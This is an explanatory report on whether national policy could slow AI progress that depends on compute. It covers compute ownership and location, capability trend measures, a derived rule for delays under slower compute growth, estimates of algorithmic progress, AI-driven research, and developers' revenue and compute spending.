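# Whether national policy can slow compute-driven AI progress when companies build and adopt AI

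## What would be slowed, and who controls it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has depended for more than a decade on a steep rise in computing power. Private companies buy and run most of that computing power, using investors' money and customers' fees. A government can tax, license, subsidise or forbid what companies do on its own territory, but the companies will adjust, and so will other countries. How far could one country slow AI progress?

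"AI progress" covers both building and adoption. Building means developing new models at the frontier, which consists of the most capable models that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. Perhaps half a dozen companies do this. Adoption is the use of finished models by firms, public bodies and individuals, and many millions of people make decisions about it. A rule can restrict one activity without directly restricting the other. For example, forbidding hospitals to use AI for diagnosis would not directly restrict frontier development. Hospitals could also go on adopting today's models for years if a government halted the training of new ones. But customers' fees help to pay for the next model, so a limit on adoption can also slow building, to the extent that developers depend on the lost fees.

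Slowdowns are most naturally measured in months. If a capability that would have arrived in January 2028 arrives in July instead because of a policy, the policy has delayed it by six months. Measuring every policy this way allows comparisons between, for example, an export ban and a company's own decision to hold a model back.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI models, along with the data centres and electricity those chips need. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. They divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure is crude because it ignores memory and software. The research organisation Epoch AI shows how much these can matter in *AI chips*, which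 reports that raw compute grew 2.6 times in a year while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times.

Developers use compute for experiments, training and inference. Experiments, many of them small, test which designs, data and training methods work. Training combines the best of these in long, expensive runs that produce a finished model. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Research compute includes both experiments and training. Many of the same chips can serve all three purposes, so a developer can move capacity between its customers and its researchers without buying anything.

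Algorithmic progress is improvement in method, which gives the same capability for less compute. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), thanks to pruning, deduplication and curation.

### Two measures of pace

Judging whether a policy has delayed the frontier requires some idea of how fast the frontier was moving. Two measures of that speed are common.

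METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes the first measure, the time horizon. METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or 80% of the time, in a stricter version). The second measure, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines the results of several dozen benchmarks into a single score. Its units have no meaning on their own, because Epoch set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

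| OpenAI model | Released | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | 167 |

The first three time horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it, along with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, from the news site The Information. Both trace back to METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure".

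The added tasks deserve as much attention as the doubling time because METR can measure a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update adds much longer tasks, though METR had to estimate how long humans would need for them.

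A second limit of the time horizon is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, and developers can train models hard on such work. Models did worse when METR added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that on real research work, at 80% success, OpenAI's models handled far shorter tasks and improved far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The time horizon is therefore a fair guide to whether frontier progress on checkable work is speeding up or slowing down, but a poor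 guide to how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

The best score on the ECI has risen more evenly. Epoch AI finds that it has followed a nearly straight line since September 2024, rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without "reasoning", the technique of working through a problem at length before answering. Using data from a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that the rise accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI assessed GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, in September 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

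These slopes show how much a delay would reduce capability. At 14 points a year, a six-month delay holds the frontier back by about 7 points, the gap between OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. On METR's measure, which doubles every 3.6 months, the same delay would leave the best model on a given date with a time horizon about a third as long as it would otherwise have had.

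Both trends rest mainly on models that the public can use, which could be a serious limitation. In November 2026 METR also published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which had given it access to internal models. Zvi's blog commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the study's central estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing AI research. The acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone. The factor of two is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because it covers one company, has a wide range, and comes from a text with key findings blacked out. If it is right, though, a government that follows only released models learns about frontier advances late, and each month of delay holds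 back about twice as much capability as the public trend implies.

### How private "largely private" is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of the large chip clusters that developers use for AI. Private owners' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by universities and governments, which once ran most of the world's major supercomputers, fell.

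Ownership has since become more concentrated within the private sector. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They are called hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale and rent much of the capacity to others.

Most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI. It also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the top laboratories, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world total and may take a much larger share within a few years. For now, a leading developer can gain compute by outbidding other users, even in a year when the world's supply of chips falls short of expectations.

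How many companies are at the frontier depends a little on who ranks them. In early September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by November Google had taken the lead on the same index and lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Because a company can go from seventh to first and back to second in under three months, a government that stopped only the leader would gain very little time.

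The website Arena ranks models differently, by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In its table for 16 to 22 November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), models from Google, Meta and Anthropic took all of the top ten places overall, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. But Kimi K3 was only 39 points behind the leader, which by the usual formula for such ratings means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. These votes measure what users like, so they are a poor measure of who can automate research.

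The owners and developers together are eight companies, all subject to American law. Five are hyperscalers and five are American frontier developers, with Google and Meta in both groups.

### Where the compute is

The best figures on where AI compute is located come from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer of October 2026. Almost every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so the trade appears in customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes for itself, based on these records and data on domestic production. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries. A November 2026 commentary on the website Freedom Bunker puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power below 5% but gives no source.

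The American share of new compute is rising. It was 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but they were less powerful. China's largest sites are also small by American standards. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

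China's share is the least certain number here. Customs records are a poor guide to smuggled chips, and Epoch's separate estimate of smuggling through the end of 2025 has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute China had. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk, which tries to count everything Chinese users can reach, estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but is confident of that only to within a factor of ten. That would be about a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The two counts have different dates, but the comparison shows that "about 10%" describes the chips inside China's borders better than all the chips available to China.

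### What "national policy" can mean

The United States could use national policy to act directly on frontier AI development, because its legislation can reach the eight companies, most of the data centres and the leading chip designers. No other state could order a pause that would cover most frontier training. So far, the US government has instead favoured expanding compute. In IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presents the country's growing share of the world's compute as an achievement and expects it to reach about 80% by 2028.

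China can also slow its own developers, but they are behind, so slowing them would not hold back the frontier. Chinese policy mainly affects the gap between China and the United States, and therefore how safe an American government would feel in slowing down. China is still a major developer, with 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 5 from South Korea, according to a Stanford count reported in La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*.

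The European Union has little compute to restrict and no company near the top of the lists above. Its power comes from its large market, where it can set conditions for selling or using AI models. These conditions affect adoption directly, but they affect the building of AI only through developers' revenue.

The supply of AI chips depends on companies in a few smaller countries. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make the memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. In principle, any one of the three governments could slow the whole world's buildout, including America's, but it is unclear whether it could withstand the pressure that would follow.

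Among the remaining countries, which make up most of the world, Britain, Germany and Japan were once powers in supercomputing, but Pilz and colleagues now describe their role in AI supercomputers as marginal. Such countries can decide how their citizens and firms use AI and whether to allow data centres. They can also work with other countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want democracies to do so, but to build faster, because they see a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

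### The chain from customers to models

Each of these governments would be acting on some part of the same chain. The chain starts with demand from firms and individuals, who pay to use AI models. Their fees, and investors who expect larger fees later, supply the money that developers and hyperscalers spend on chips. The chips need data centres with enough electricity to run them. Part of the compute serves customers, and part goes to research, meaning the experiments and training that produce new models. Developers use some of these models immediately in the next round of research and sell others. When the models they sell can do more than earlier ones, customers find more uses for them and demand grows again.

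## How much progress slows when compute grows more slowly

A government that limits compute slows AI progress only indirectly, by leaving developers with fewer chips for research than they had planned for. The delay depends on how much of their progress came from having more chips each year. Researchers disagree about that, and the answer changes the value of almost every compute policy by a factor of two or three.

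Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer the simplest account in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They treat growth in compute as the cause of growth in time horizons. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially over roughly the same years.

### From compute to time horizons

Their first equation describes finished models:

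Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The product A × C is called effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

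The left side is the speed of improvement. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Economists use equations of this form for research in general, usually with the number of researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use experimental compute instead because they assume that compute, not staff, is the main bottleneck. Much of the later dispute is about this assumption.

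Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage improvements. Methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. After a period of adjustment, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So the time horizon has two sources of growth, training compute and methods, and both depend on compute growing. If developers increase training and experiments in step, the two equations reduce to one:

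growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

Here c is a constant. If research compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

For c to be constant, F has to be a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with almost the same methods, so A is fixed and only C varies. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and for Llama they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat short of the line, likely in part because Meta trained every size of Llama on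 the same amount of data, which was too little for the largest one. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope implies that ten times the training compute, with the same methods, makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is decent evidence for the first equation over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but it is no evidence for the second, because methods hardly change within a family. The case for the second equation is that compute and time horizons both rose steadily for years, but other inputs, most obviously research staff, rose too. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff to the equation and assume hiring continues as before, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

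### The delay rule

Whitfill and colleagues do not state a rule for delays, but one follows from their result in a few lines. Let g be the usual monthly growth rate of research compute. Over D normal months, the logarithm of the time horizon rises by c × g × D. If compute grows at only r times its usual rate during those months, the logarithm rises by c × r × g × D, which leaves a shortfall of c × g × D × (1 − r). Once growth returns to normal, the time horizon recovers c × g per month, so making up the shortfall takes

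delay = D × (1 − r) months

For example, 12 months at half the usual compute growth delays progress by 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 6 months. A year with no compute growth delays it by 12 months. The constants c and g cancel out, so the rule does not depend on how fast compute or capabilities normally grow.

"Half the usual growth" means half on a logarithmic scale. If a developer's research compute usually triples in a year, half the usual growth multiplies it by about 1.7 (the square root of 3), not by 2. A sudden loss of chips can be converted into a delay in the same way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the world's stock of AI chips multiplies by about 3.3 each year, so it doubles every seven months. A developer whose research compute grew at that rate would fall seven months behind if it suddenly lost half its compute.

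If compute growth slows permanently, the delay to AI progress keeps growing, which explains the long delays in the projection by Whitfill and colleagues. They took OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. By the delay rule, a four-year delay after about five years of slower growth means that compute is growing at roughly a fifth of its old rate. At 80% success, the one-month horizon would arrive seven years late, because it was already further away and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

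The rule leaves out at least three things. First, methods would keep improving for some months after compute stopped growing. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment period because they expect it to be short, but it matters for a policy that lasts only a year. Suppose that, at the end of a year with frozen compute, methods are improving half as fast as before. Under the second equation, they will still have improved about 70% as much as usual over the year. If methods normally account for about half of all progress, as one estimate in the study implies, the frontier will then be about eight months behind, not twelve. The other four months of delay appear later, because researchers will have used up the easier ideas and methods will improve more slowly than usual for a while after compute starts growing again.

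Second, developers may build faster than usual once the slowdown ends. Twelve months at half the usual growth rate cause a delay of six months, but another twelve months at 1.25 times the usual rate reduce it to three. A policy that only postpones chip deliveries can therefore lose much of its effect afterwards.

The third omission works in the opposite direction. The largest models in the test fell below the line, which may mean that additional compute helps less and less. When Whitfill and colleagues let the line bend, the fit improved slightly, to 0.972, and the projected delays became much longer. In the same projection, a one-week time horizon arrived seven years late instead of two. They do not consider the evidence for the bend strong.

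### How fast methods improve

How much a limit on compute can achieve depends on how much progress comes from better methods, and estimates of this differ widely. The usual reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons to estimate a similar improvement of about 3.5 times a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the figure was about 4 times a year, according to the forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

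Other estimates fall far outside this cluster. The highest, 16 to 60× per year for 2023 to 2025, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks for the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. This measures how quickly followers' compute needs fall for a level of capability that already exists. Followers can copy methods and use distillation, and distillation does not help the leader go beyond its own best model, so the figure probably overstates how fast methods improve at the frontier. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× per year when the data and model size stay the same.

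In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the work on the 2024 estimate, raises his best guess to 10 times a year. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and says his guess might change from day to day. The 2024 estimate covered only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The new one includes the later stages, where developers have recently made large gains but publish very little about the compute they used.

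We can set a lower bound on the effect of a compute limit by assuming, contrary to Whitfill and colleagues, that methods would improve at the same rate whatever happened to compute. Capability depends on the product of compute and the efficiency of methods, so a freeze on compute would remove only compute's share of the growth. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, that share is a little over half, and a 12-month freeze delays progress by about six months. If methods improve 10-fold, the share is about a third and the delay is about four months. Halving compute growth for 12 months would delay progress by two or three months, compared with six under the delay rule.

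### Whether better methods need more compute

Where the true figure falls between these two ends depends on how much researchers need growing compute to improve their methods. To study this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. He then used the paper that introduced each improvement to estimate how many operations its experiments had required and how powerful the hardware was.

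Most of the 36 improvements took little compute to develop. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be developed without training a whole model. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett calculated that about half of the improvements would still have been possible if no researcher had been allowed more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. He got the same result for a cap of eight H100 chips. He concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

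However, the compute needed for these improvements is rising. Among improvements that used a significant number of operations, the operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the power of the hardware by about 2.1. If this continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That is still a tiny fraction of what the leading developers have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's data centres at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

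Barnett's figures are probably too low. He counts only successful, published experiments, so he misses the failures and the later, larger experiments that showed whether an idea still worked at scale. He also leaves out the leading companies' closed models and everything that happens after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a released model, and 10% to final training runs. OpenAI would probably not use so much compute on experiments if eight chips could do half the job. But Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully than researchers who have plenty.

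Even an idea that takes little compute to discover may need a great deal of compute before it is worth much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations saved a modest amount of compute regardless of the model's size, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The Transformer, compared with the LSTM design it replaced, reduced it by a factor of about 8 at the lower of two performance levels they tested and 29 at the higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the saving becomes 352-fold, even for an early version of the Transformer.

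One other change, a new balance between model size and the amount of training data, behaved similarly. By their estimate, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could trace between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. At small scale, all the innovations together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

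If this is right, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is a few old ideas producing larger gains as developers add compute. A limit on compute would then slow both parts of effective compute, and the delay would be close to what the delay rule gives. Someone could still have invented the Transformer under Barnett's cap, but that would matter little, because nobody could have got most of its benefit under the same cap.

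But the evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models have, and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho and colleagues had earlier found negligible effects of scale in data on published models, but those data were poorly suited to detecting them. Ho now thinks these effects were important, along with better training data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and developers can buy or produce better data with money and labour as well as compute.

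Past dependence on scale may also be a poor guide to how researchers would behave under a lasting limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had no reason to look for others. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Researchers would have little time to change direction during a short slowdown, so the delay rule is probably more reliable for a one-year slowdown than for a ten-year one.

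### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer that is short of chips can hire more people to think harder about which experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works, using data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years. The more heavily companies shift towards compute in response to such a change, the better the two inputs substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures this, with values above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, meaning companies need both.

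Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers close substitutes. But perhaps only experiments near the size of a frontier model matter, and these have required more compute as models have grown. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, this means that adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

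Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data, so it cannot vary with prices, and the second estimate comes out near zero almost automatically. They acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for experiments getting larger as frontier models do. It is still unclear whether labour can replace compute, and the question will matter more when AI does much of the labour.

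### Did compute rise in step with progress?

Whitfill and colleagues used data up to 2025, so later events offer a rough test. Time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in their data. If the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of research compute, the doubling time of compute must also have roughly halved. Training compute for notable models had been multiplying by 4 to 5 each year, so it would now have to multiply by almost 20.

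None of the public figures comes close. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in yearly compute spending at 3 times for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. Barnett uses a figure of about 1.3 times a year for the growth in chip performance per dollar, which brings the growth in compute to perhaps 4 and 5 times. These figures include inference for customers, so research compute could have grown faster than the total. But most of OpenAI's compute already went to research in 2024, so that share cannot have risen enough to make up the difference.

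As far as outsiders can tell, compute therefore did not rise in step. The time horizon is a noisy measure, but the Epoch Capabilities Index also shows a speed-up. Ho likewise wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run.

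The projection for 2033 already looks doubtful for the same reason. A work month is about four work weeks, so a model that can handle a week's work is only two doublings from the one-month milestone. At the recent rate, a model would reach it in the first half of 2027, two years ahead of even the old trend. The projection assumes that compute growth will slow from about 2028, so nobody can test that part yet. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's example that money is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

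The speed-up alone does not refute the delay rule, because c cancels out of it. If developers now get more from each additional chip, losing a month of compute growth still delays progress by a month, but more capability is lost in that month. The rule fails only to the extent that the additional progress would have happened without more compute. In the extreme case where all of it would have, compute growth would account for about half of today's pace, and a 12-month freeze would delay progress by about six months instead of twelve. Twelve months at half the usual growth would then cause a delay of about three months, close to the earlier lower bound of two to three months from estimates of algorithmic progress. A reasonable range for the delay from such a slowdown is therefore two to six months, where six months is the delay rule's estimate.

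### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues do not include AI that does AI research in their equations. They say that their assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster on the same hardware, and that their model holds only until such a process begins.

A limit on chips does not change how many human researchers a developer employs, but the developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips as its methods improve. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number it can run is its inference compute divided by the compute each one needs, which better methods reduce. If methods improve threefold in a year, a developer with a frozen stock of chips can run three times as many AI researchers at the end of the year as at the beginning. These can then improve the methods further. How far this goes depends on whether labour can replace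 compute, which is unresolved. If every good idea needs a large experiment to confirm it, the additional researchers will mostly be waiting for chips to run those experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would speed up with no growth in chips or staff. They multiply three quantities: how strongly methods respond to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and how strongly AI capability responds to better methods. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. They set the first quantity at 1 because methods and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They take the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where gaining 6.5 points takes about 2.7 times as much effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore make research at least 15% more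 productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which Claude models gained 16 points. They think the staff probably overestimated the effect, so 9% may be too high as an average for the period. They also think the figure is rising as models improve.

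At 9% the product of the three quantities is about 0.6. Methods would then still need growing compute in the long run, and the delay rule would still give the eventual delay, but that delay would take longer to appear. In the same equations, methods would go on improving after a freeze began for more than twice as long as without AI's help, so a one-year freeze might have delayed progress by only a few months by the time it ended. If the product rose above 1, progress would speed up even on a fixed stock of chips. A freeze could still slow progress but would no longer stop it, and the delay rule would overstate the freeze's effect by more each year.

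The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, contributed very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. However, when METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents quickly found cheap improvements but stalled after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check easily, which would produce spurts of progress until another part of research became the bottleneck. Ho thinks compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but still gives about a 15% chance that methods will at some point improve 100,000-fold in a single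 year.

A government limit on compute delays progress by more months if it takes effect while developers still depend on people and growing numbers of chips than if it takes effect after AI has taken over much of the research. In its study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent speed-up to AI doing AI research, which suggests that this shift has already begun there.

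## How customers and investors pay for compute

A government can slow the growth of research compute without restricting chips, by reducing the money developers can spend on them. It could limit what customers may use AI for, or make it harder to borrow for data centres. How well this would work depends on how much of the money comes from customers, and on what developers do with their chips when customers leave.

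### What customers pay

Developers usually report revenue as an annualised run rate, which scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. Investors had estimated $70 billion, but Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that they had used Anthropic's method of calculation, which differs from OpenAI's. Neither run rate is audited, and the gap between them is only approximate because the methods differ.

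Anthropic has grown much faster than it expected. In November 2025 it was aiming for revenue of about $15 billion in 2026 and up to $70 billion in 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its October run rate is already above the 2028 target. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If Anthropic repeated October's increase for three months, growth would be about 48%, so it had not slowed further by then.

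Existing customers account for much of this growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then.

That makes the number of users a poor guide to revenue. A weekly count treats someone who asks one free question the same as an engineer who runs coding agents all day. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably under 10% did. By August, OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users and more than two million business customers, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses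 $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*. OpenAI reported these figures while it was preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from businesses. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), and many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. About 250 customers each spent at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. A rule that changed how a few hundred large firms use AI could therefore cost Anthropic more than a rule covering millions of private users.

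These firms may also cut their spending without government action. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been looking for ways to use Claude less as it develops its own models. Khaleej Times also cites a Capgemini study in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. The study measured intentions, and companies that move some work to cheaper models may still spend more on AI overall.

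### How much compute goes to research

Revenue funds a developer's research only if the developer spends it on compute that customers do not use. Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO) gives the most detailed recent evidence of how a developer divides its compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. It attributes up to 7% to free access to Claude and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

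A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44% and research and internal use for at least 52%. The share going to customers has since fallen, while revenue grew 14-fold and Anthropic's cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Each dollar of revenue therefore uses much less compute than before. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 also went to research, so Anthropic is probably not an exception.

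The percentages are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips because Anthropic pays different prices for different hardware. The share for research and internal use includes ordinary office work that staff do with Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

### How far spending runs ahead of revenue

Until recently, investors paid for most of what the leading developers spent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Customers' fees covered less than 40% of the costs. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

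Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, but its revenue has since overtaken its compute bill:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 | $8.1 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.82 | $0.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | about $1.70 | $0.6 billion |

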